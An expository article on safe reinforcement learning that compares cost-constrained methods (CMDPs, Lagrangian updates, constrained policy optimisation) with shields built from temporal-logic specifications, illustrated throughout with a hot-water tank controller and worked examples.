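# Black-Box and White-Box Approaches to Safe Reinforcement Learning: Cost Constraints, Shields and What Each Must Know

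## What black-box and white-box mean in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent's environment changes and returns the reward, a number that scores the result. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and driving software. An agent that does not yet know what an action does has to try it, and the trial may crash a vehicle or damage a machine. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of methods that make such harm rare, or rule it out, during learning and after deployment.

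The example used throughout is a hot-water tank from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is, though nobody knows exactly how. The controller can only open or close the valve. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must hold each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within those limits, it should use as little energy as possible.

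The three-second rule makes the task harder because the tank can gain 6 litres in three seconds with the valve open and lose 3 with it closed. A controller can therefore make an overflow unavoidable while the tank still has room.

Some vocabulary. The *state* is the information that describes the situation at one moment: here the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved. An *action* is what the agent can do, here opening or closing the valve. The *reward* could be the energy used in the last second, with a minus sign. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The transition function is what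 people mean by the environment's *dynamics*. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where τ is one run under the policy and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent can do this without ever seeing P.

That objective does not distinguish an overflow from a high energy bill. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. The first two change the objective that training optimises, while blocking leaves it unchanged and changes which actions reach the environment. A separate cost function has a clear advantage over a reshaped reward because the designer can set a limit on harm without deciding how much energy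 one overflow is worth.

### Constraining the cost

The usual formal setting for the cost approach is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an MDP with extra cost functions C₁, …, C_m and limits d₁, …, d_m. Each cost function assigns a number to a transition, just as the reward function does. The expected total cost of a policy is

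$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

and the problem is to find

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within every budget. This definition has barely changed since. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) lets rewards and costs be random, but still uses reward to measure task performance and cost to measure safety. Lagrangian methods, which subtract weighted cost from reward, and constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update, both search for the highest-reward policy within the budgets using observed rewards and costs.

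The budget applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose the tank incurs a cost of 1 for every second in which it overflows. Without discounting, a policy that lets it overflow for one second in every run has an expected cost of 1, and so does a policy that lets it overflow for ten seconds in one run out of ten. Both policies satisfy a budget of 1, although neither does what the tank's owner asked for.

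Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for a stricter problem, in which every transition must keep its cost below a limit. Their example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A single violation permanently ruins the task, even if the average cost is low. They also distinguish methods that stay within the limit throughout training from methods that only aim to do so once the policy has converged.

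### Putting a shield between agent and environment

A shield checks actions against a safety requirement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions built on the *risk* of an action: the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. As a formula,

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s',h-1),$$

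where p_min(s′, h−1) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the steps that remain. The designer chooses a threshold δ. A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses and offers it only the actions whose risk is at most δ:

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s)=\{a : \mathrm{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\}.$$

A *post-shield* acts after the agent has chosen. It passes an acceptable action through and replaces any other:

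$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \mathrm{risk}(s,a)\le\delta,\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The function f is the fallback, which could be as simple as a fixed braking action. Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier called the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding. Their version uses no probabilities and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the modelled environment does.

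When the tank holds 98 litres and the valve is closed and free to move, opening it could bring in 6 litres before the controller may close it again. If the designer tolerates no risk, a pre-shield offers the agent only "close". A post-shield lets the agent pick "open" but sends "close" to the valve instead.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. A post-shield does not require this and can also guard a policy that has already been trained. If it is used during training, however, the reward that follows a refused action comes from the replacement, not from the action the agent picked. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent for the refused action or crediting that action with the reward its replacement earned. With either method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the post-shield has to stay in place after training.

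A shield's threshold δ applies to each action as it comes up, whereas a CMDP budget limits the expected total cost over a whole run. Setting both to 0.05 therefore imposes different constraints.

### Three uses of "black-box"

Papers in this field use "black-box" for three different things, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a method needs.

Sometimes the black box is the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) use the term for an environment known only through what the agent observes as it goes. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) likewise aim to require no prior knowledge of the system. Neither method is given the environment's dynamics, but the first still needs episodes that end in a recognisable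 failure, and the second needs a formal statement of which behaviour is undesired.

Elsewhere, "black box" means a simulator that a designer can run but not inspect. Zhao and colleagues use the term this way in their survey and give the example of a digital twin, a software copy of a physical system. Someone with a digital twin can feed it the current state and a candidate action, look at the predicted next state, and reject the action before the real machine moves. An agent in Bethell's setting gets no such preview. Such a simulator is valuable, but Zhao, He and Liu (2022) say in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* that these models are hard to build for complex environments. Their method uses recorded transitions instead.

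"Black-box" can also describe the controller. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, write of a "black-box controller", such as a neural network, and call the system's dynamics "unknown". Either property can occur without the other. Alshiekh and colleagues treated the agent as a black box in an experiment with the submarine game *Seaquest*, while their shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen from the game's simulator. A shield does not depend on how the agent works inside, so a shield with an explicit model can guard an agent whose inner workings are unknown.

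When comparing cost constraints with shields, the relevant distinction is how much is known about the environment. A method is white-box if its designer has an explicit model of the safety-relevant dynamics before learning starts, and black-box if there is no such model and the method must rely on information from interacting with the environment.

Zhao and colleagues divide things more finely, though only for methods that correct each action during training:

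- White-box dynamics: the designer has the equations. One example assumes that a vehicle moves like an idealised bicycle, which makes a guarantee possible and makes the method hard to move to other machines.
- Black-box dynamics: the designer has a simulator and tests candidate actions in it.
- Learned dynamics: the method fits a model to data collected beforehand.

They find that weaker assumptions lead to weaker guarantees. Explicit equations or a perfect simulator can support a firm guarantee for a particular system, a dataset tends to support a probabilistic one, and the methods that assume least generally offer no guarantee for individual steps. The scheme does not cover every method. Waga and colleagues learn a model during training rather than from earlier data, and Bethell and colleagues train a classifier of safe and unsafe actions without modelling the dynamics.

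Cost-constrained learning is not, strictly speaking, a black-box or white-box shield, because no component checks the policy's action before it reaches the environment. Comparisons often group it with black-box methods because it can run without a model. Bethell and colleagues, for example, list Lagrangian methods among the techniques for black-box environments and test their own shield against one. But the CMDP definition allows a known transition function, and the shields just mentioned work without one. Some methods also combine cost constraints with action checks. Conservative Safety Critics, one of the methods in the 2023 survey, learns an estimate of future cost and then resamples the agent's action until the estimate is low enough.

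"Cost or shield" and "black-box or white-box" are separate distinctions, though they coincide in many papers. An experiment that compares a Lagrangian learner with a shield that has a correct model varies both the mechanism and the information. If the shield performs better, we can't tell from that result alone whether the mechanism or the information was responsible.

### What each side receives for the tank

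| | Cost learner | Designer of a shield with a model | Designer of a shield without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | A cost after each step, and a budget | A safety specification | A safety specification |
| Limits on inflow and outflow | Not supplied | Supplied | Not supplied; the learning algorithm sees the flows as they occur |
| Heater's energy use | The agent learns it from reward | The agent learns it from reward | The agent learns it from reward |

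Someone has to define harm in every column. For the cost learner, a person writes a function that returns, say, 1 whenever the tank is full or empty or the valve moves too soon. A CMDP cost depends only on the current transition, so the function can express the three-second rule only if the state includes the time since the valve last moved. The agent then has to learn from experience, including overflows, that it shouldn't open the valve at 98 litres.

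The designer of the white-box shield writes down the flow limits. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer also reduces the water level to three labels (below 1 litre, 1 to 99, above 99) and states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. The designer does not need to know how likely each flow rate is or how the heater behaves. White-box knowledge here covers only the part of the environment that bears on safety, but it must be correct about that part. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the guarantee would no longer apply.

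Waga and colleagues use the same tank to test shielding without a model. They simplify the flows to whole litres and withhold the rule that turns flows into water levels. Their algorithm receives only the valve commands, the flows and a reading of "low", "safe" or "high", and must infer how the tank behaves from these.

### What to compare

*Reliance on environment knowledge* covers everything a person must supply before the agent's first action, and what happens to safety when some of it is missing or wrong. Evidence comes from the assumptions of theorems and from experiments that count safety violations with a correct model, a faulty model and no model. The term also covers harm done while gathering data. For example, the shield of Bethell and colleagues needs no model, but by default it leaves the agent unprotected for the first 1,000 episodes.

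*Deployability* covers what it takes to get a method running and keep it running, namely expertise, software, computing time before and during operation, and any components that must stay on after training. It also includes whether the protection covers the learning period or only the finished policy. Pranger and Könighofer, who build shielding software, say that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning because tools are missing and models are difficult to write. Trials on physical machines are the best evidence of deployability, because simulations can measure computing time and violations but leave out faulty sensors and most of the engineering.

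*Interpretability* is whether a person can find out why a method allowed or refused an action, and can check the reason. A readable specification helps, but only tests with people can show whether they understand a particular decision. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether shields can be explained in ways that increase trust. Trust differs from interpretability, because people can trust an explanation that is wrong. For the tank, a fair test would be to show an operator a refusal to open the valve at 95 litres and ask which rule and which flow limit produced it.

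## What theory says about learning from a cost signal

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and cannot directly handle the budget in a CMDP. The Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, and adjusts the size of the penalty until the cost matches the budget.

### The Lagrangian method

For one cost function with budget d, the Lagrangian is

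$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier λ is the price. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC. The right price depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent doesn't know, so the algorithm searches for it by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the multiplier at λₖ and train a policy πₖ on the reward R − λₖC.
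2. Measure the cost of πₖ and move the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is under it, but never drops below zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that training a policy to convergence before each multiplier update can take too much computation, so many algorithms update the policy and the multiplier in parallel, with the policy changing faster.

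A one-step example shows how this behaves. The agent has a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky action with reward 2 and cost 1. The budget is 0.25. If the agent takes the risk with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p and its expected cost is p. The best policy therefore takes the risk a quarter of the time and earns 1.25. The Lagrangian is

$$L=1+p-\lambda(p-0.25)=1+0.25\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,p.$$

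When λ is below 1, L is highest at p = 1, so the agent always takes the risk, and when λ is above 1, L is highest at p = 0. When λ equals 1, p drops out of the formula and L is 1.25 for every policy, so no value of λ makes p = 0.25 the only optimum.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. A risky round exceeds the budget by 0.75 and raises the multiplier by 0.075. A safe round is 0.25 under budget and lowers it by 0.025.

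| Round | Multiplier | Action | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | rises from 0 to 0.975 | risky | 1 |
| 15 | 1.050 | safe | 0 |
| 16 | 1.025 | safe | 0 |
| 17 | 1.000 | tie, broken here in favour of safe | 0 |
| 18 | 0.975 | risky | 1 |
| 19 | 1.050 | safe | 0 |

The multiplier passes 1 after 14 updates, all of which follow risky rounds. After that, one round in four is risky. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 0.25, but every policy is either always risky or always safe.

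The learner also never makes up for its first 14 rounds. As long as the multiplier hasn't hit zero, it equals the step size times the total overspend so far. A multiplier that hovers around 1 therefore means a total overspend of about 10, and the long-run average reaches the budget only because later rounds dilute that excess. A step size of 1 would cut the opening run to two risky rounds but make the multiplier swing more widely. Starting the multiplier at 2 would avoid the opening violations, but the agent would play safe for about 40 rounds and forgo the extra reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* warns that a high starting value isn't enough in general. Once the multiplier has come down, the agent may learn a new skill that requires a much higher multiplier, and the updates may not raise it in time.

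### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

Two theorems about this method seem to contradict each other. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues proved that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues proved that some constrained problems cannot be solved with any fixed multiplier.

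To see how both can hold, let q(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. For a policy within budget, the penalty term never lowers L below the policy's reward, so q(λ) is at least the best reward available within the budget. The *duality gap* is the lowest value of q(λ) minus that best reward. Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

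This isn't obvious, because neither reward nor cost is a convex or concave function of the policy. The proof represents each policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state–action pair. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums over this measure. A mixture of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy earns a reward of 1 at cost 0 and another earns 2 at cost 1, some policy earns 1.25 at cost 0.25. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and the result follows from standard duality theory.

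In the one-step example, q(λ) is 2 at λ = 0, falls to its minimum of 1.25 at λ = 1 and rises to 1.5 at λ = 2. The best constrained policy also has a return of 1.25, so the gap is zero. However, the policy that always takes the risk scores 1.25 at λ = 1 too. The theorem therefore gives the right λ and the right value, but not which of the tied policies to use.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that patrols three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitored sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the task. Suppose a designer instead rewards the agent with 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step at a site. If both site rewards are below 1, the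 agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one site's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

The optimal constrained policies are provably always among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may tie with them. Such ties are probably common. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP often needs a randomised one, and whenever it does, there must be a tie. If there is no tie, the ordinary Lagrangian method finds the right policy.

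Where ties exist, a designer can't stop training at an arbitrary round and deploy the latest policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* had described the Lagrangian method as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction only for the policy at convergence. In the patrol example the policies never converge, so even that guarantee doesn't apply. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated the policy and multiplier in parallel, the policy also lagged behind the multiplier. In a run of 400,000 short episodes, the multiplier crossed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about episode 390,000.

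One remedy is to save every policy produced during training and choose among them at random, but this is impractical when each is a large neural network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. Under their assumptions, the agent's long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, and its reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step can stray from its requirement. The system must keep receiving the cost signal for as long as it runs. The guarantee suits patrolling better than the water tank because a patrol can make up for a neglected site later, while careful control can't undo an overflow.

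The zero-gap theorem holds only approximately when a neural network represents the policy. If the network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They acknowledge that commonly used networks often output only the mean of the action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't imitate every policy. Their convergence proof also assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the multiplier. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap vanished when they solved each policy step exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step.

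### Predicting the cost of an update

The Lagrangian method raises the price only after the agent has overspent. Constrained policy optimisation tries to predict what an update will cost before making it. It relies on the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy from the start. Each update has five steps:

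1. **Collect data.** The agent runs the current policy πₖ and estimates its cost J_C(πₖ) and the advantages.
2. **Set a trust region.** The algorithm considers only policies close to πₖ, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The data come from states that πₖ visits, and they say little about a policy that goes elsewhere.
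3. **Predict the cost.** A candidate π must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d.$$

4. **Linearise and solve.** A network may have thousands of weights, so the algorithm replaces reward and predicted cost by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one. It computes a fresh multiplier for this simpler problem each time, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds.
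5. **Recover if necessary.** If no candidate in the trust region meets the linearised constraint, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that lowers cost.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that such predictions have the same value and slope as the true quantity at the current policy. They become less reliable further away. In the one-step example, the prediction is exact at any distance because expected cost is p. A learner that starts at p = 0.1 can raise p to 0.25 and stay there without oscillating. One that starts at p = 1 has to go through the recovery step first.

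In longer tasks the new policy visits different states, and the prediction is off. *Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds the damage:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. If κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the numerator is about 0.014 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the bound allows the policy to exceed its budget by about 140. If cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

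Reducing the permitted excess to 1, with ε_C unchanged, would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. The paper notes that updates small enough to carry a firm guarantee are too small to be practical, and it presents the algorithm as an approximation to them. The bound also assumes exact averages, whereas the algorithm estimates them from samples. In the experiments, the cost also included the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, as predicted by a learned model, to leave a margin. Simulated robots stayed much closer to their budgets than the bound requires, but this result comes from those tasks and does not follow from the theorem.

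### What an average budget allows

An average budget doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. If thirty-nine episodes have cost 0 and one has cost 1,000, the average is 25, which meets a budget of 25 per episode.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, compare a damage budget that must hold on average with one that must hold in every episode. In their example, going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. Under an average budget of 5, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About one episode in six then has no damage, and about 13% have more than 10 units. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Following this policy requires tracking the damage so far, so Castellano and colleagues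 add the remaining budget to the state.

They then define k\*(s, a) as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain of never overspending:

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{damage}}(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The indicator is 1 if the transition to s′ can cause damage. A policy stays within the limit exactly when it never picks an action whose k\* exceeds the remaining budget. This gives a list of permitted actions, much like a pre-shield's. The formula depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, just as the tank's shield required the limits on the flows but not their probabilities.

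Other researchers keep the learning algorithm and change the objective. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that also tracks the remaining budget and sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to keep each state within its limit with high probability. It uses a trust region and a recovery step like those above, but states that approximation errors can still push an update over the limit.

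A softer option is to constrain a measure of risk. *TRC* (2023) does this with *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the 40 episodes above, the worst 5% are two episodes with an average cost of 500, so a limit of 25 on this measure would reject the policy. But if the cost of 1,000 occurs only once in 1,000 episodes, the worst 5% average 20 and the policy passes. The designer still has to decide how rare a disaster must be before the constraint permits it.

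### Does learning require violations?

These stricter limits describe the policy that training should produce, but not how an agent can find it without doing harm on the way. There is a simple argument that an agent with no prior knowledge can't do this. Suppose two environments are identical except for one action the agent has never tried, which is harmless and brings high reward in one but causes damage in the other. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it must treat them alike. It will either try the action and do harm in one environment, or never try it and miss the best policy in the other.

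The argument still allows the agent to avoid harm by giving up reward. To do so, the agent must know of at least one harmless action, and an agent with no prior knowledge does not know of any.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events in training, and ask how many it needs. They begin with a row of slot machines, some of which sometimes cause damage. The agent pulls the machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. If a machine causes damage with probability μ, the agent pulls it 1/μ times on average before discarding it. With three bad machines whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the agent makes 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls of bad machines on average, and suffers exactly three damaging events. It never discards a harmless machine.

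Tolerating some damage makes the problem harder, because one accident no longer shows that a machine should be discarded. Suppose the designer accepts machines that fail up to 10% of the time. The agent may need an average of about 146 pulls to catch each machine that fails more often, while wrongly discarding at most 5% of machines that fail no more than 5% of the time.

For full MDPs, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe state–action pair:

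$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can happen, and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and visible damage. With 1,000 state–action pairs, ρ = 0.1 and a delay of 3, the bound is about 276,000 samples. The total is finite, so the agent needn't go on causing damage forever. However, the proof lets the learner sample any state–action pair on request. A simulator allows that, and damage in a simulator hurts nobody. A physical tank does not.

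Learning what is dangerous can take far less data than learning what is best. In the paper on almost-sure constraints, Castellano and colleagues estimate that learning k\* takes roughly 1/μ samples per state–action pair, where μ is now the smallest probability of any transition that can occur. Learning a near-optimal policy takes roughly 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), where ε is the tolerated loss of reward. With μ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100 samples compared with 100 million. The advantage shrinks as accidents become rarer, and rare accidents are often the ones that matter most. A failure that happens once in a million attempts takes about a million attempts to notice.

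Results on CMDPs with average budgets support the same conclusion. Under *relaxed feasibility* the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, while under *strict feasibility* it may not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives sample sizes that grow as SAH³/ε² for the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The *Slater constant* ζ is the gap between the budget and the cost of the most cautious policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the relaxed version needs no more data than unconstrained learning. The strict version needs (H/ζ)² times as much, which is 400 times for H = 100 and ζ = 5.

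A learner can be sure of staying within budget only if it aims below the budget, and any margin it leaves reduces its reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) shows that the learner must estimate cost to within ε(1 − γ)ζ. To get within 1 of the best reward at γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, it must estimate cost to within 0.05. The paper also proves a lower bound, so a better algorithm can't remove the extra difficulty of guaranteeing that the learner stays within budget.

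"Strict" is misleading here because the requirement in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) applies to the policy the algorithm returns, not to the episodes it used to find it. The paper also notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, though any positive lower bound will do.

An agent can at least stop accumulating violations during learning. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) counts only the cost above the limit, so episodes under the limit can't offset those over it, and shows that the total can stay below a constant however long the agent runs. This holds with high probability even if the agent must first estimate how much slack the constraints leave and find a policy that satisfies them. The bound on the length of that opening phase grows with the fourth power of 1/ρ, where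 ρ now stands for the slack, so halving the slack makes the bound 16 times larger.

The argument no longer applies if the agent starts with some knowledge, most simply a policy already known to be safe. If the first policy stays within budget on average, the idealised update behind constrained policy optimisation ensures that every later policy does too. Other methods start from a known safe region and expand it, assuming that nearby actions have similar effects. For the tank, a safe starting policy could be to open the valve below 20 litres and close it above 80. An operator might trust that rule because it follows from the flow limits, or because the plant has run that way for years. The second reason requires no model, but it still gives the agent information that it didn't have to gather by causing accidents.

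A shield can guarantee safety from the first action if its designer gives it a correct model. A shield that learns must acquire that knowledge during training, like any other learner. *ProSh* (2025) proposes a model-free shield whose guarantee depends on how accurately a learned critic estimates future cost. That estimate is poor early in training, and the paper leaves safety in this period to future work, suggesting a safety margin that adapts as the critic improves.

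## What can be proved with a known model and a formal specification

To guarantee that a water tank never overflows, its designer needs rules that a program can check and a model of how the water level can change. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from these and prove that no agent using it can break the rules, however little the agent has learned. The proof gets harder once the designer accepts a small probability of harm, because a shield that checks actions one at a time may allow a series of individually acceptable actions whose combined risk is too high.

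### The tank's rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, X φ that it holds at the next step, F φ that it holds now or at some later step, and φ U ψ that it holds until ψ does. With one step per second, the tank's safety specification is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\\
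&\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{open})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line requires that the tank never run dry or overflow. The middle line requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stay closed for two more seconds, three in total. The bottom line is the same rule for opening.

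All of these are *safety* properties. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, in which every violation has a *bad prefix*, a finite run of events that nothing later can put right. For the tank, "open, closed, open" is a bad prefix. "The tank must be half full at some point" is not a safety property, because a tank that has not yet been half full might still become so. This rule has no bad prefixes, so a shield can't enforce it by blocking them. However, a designer can often approximate such a rule with a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples, a deadline ("reach the target within 30 minutes") and a requirement that a delivery drone not drain its battery before it arrives.

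### From the rules to a shield

The construction has five steps:

1. **Turn the specification into an automaton.** An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one observation and one action at a time. The tank's automaton must keep track of the valve's position and how much longer the valve has to hold it. It enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken.
2. **Write the abstraction.** A second automaton describes how the water level can change. It must accept every sequence of events that the real tank can produce, and it may accept others as well. It contains no probabilities.
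3. **Combine the two into a game.** Each state of the game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other. An "environment" player picks the next observation and a "system" player picks the valve command. The system loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. **Find the winning region.** The algorithm starts from the losing states and works backwards. In each round it adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a state already on the list. It stops when a round adds nothing. The states that never made the list form the winning region W.
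5. **Read off the permitted actions.** In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\},$$

where δ(g, l, a) is the next state of the game.

If the tank's level is measured in whole litres, the problem is small enough to solve by hand. With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed it stays the same or falls by 1. Levels 0 and 100 are violations.

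In the first round, the algorithm finds the states where a violation that the system can't prevent could occur in the next second. These are levels 98 and 99 if the valve has to stay open, and level 1 if it has to stay closed. In the second round, the algorithm adds states that can lead to these, namely levels 96 and 97 when the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and level 2 when it must stay closed for two more. A third round adds no new states.

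| Valve | Seconds it must still hold | Levels outside the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 96 to 99 |
| Open | 1 | 98 and 99 |
| Open | 0 | none |
| Closed | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 |
| Closed | 0 | none |

Only 9 of the 594 combinations are lost. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise report that most states in their game are winning.

The shield's limits follow from the table. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level a second later is at most 95 with two seconds left to hold, which is inside the winning region. If it opens at 94, the level could reach 96, and the tank could then overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Direct addition gives the same answer, since 93 plus three seconds at 2 litres a second is 99.

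At the other end, the valve may not close below 4 litres, because closing it at 4 leaves at least 3 after a second, which is enough, while closing it at 3 could leave 2, which is too little. A valve that opens at a low level therefore has to stay open until the tank reaches 4. The limit applies only to closing, so a valve that has already been closed for three seconds can stay closed until the level is down to 1 litre, and must then open. Once it is open, the level cannot fall any further, because the inflow is at least 1 litre a second and the outflow at most 1.

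### The two theorems and their condition

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of this construction. The first, *correctness*, means that every run of the agent, shield and environment together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. Every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the run in the region whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only such actions. Because the run starts in the region and the error state lies outside it, the run never reaches the error state.

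*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield meets this condition by constructing such an environment. In it, every move that the abstraction allows is equally likely, so any sequence of events that could cause a violation has a positive probability.

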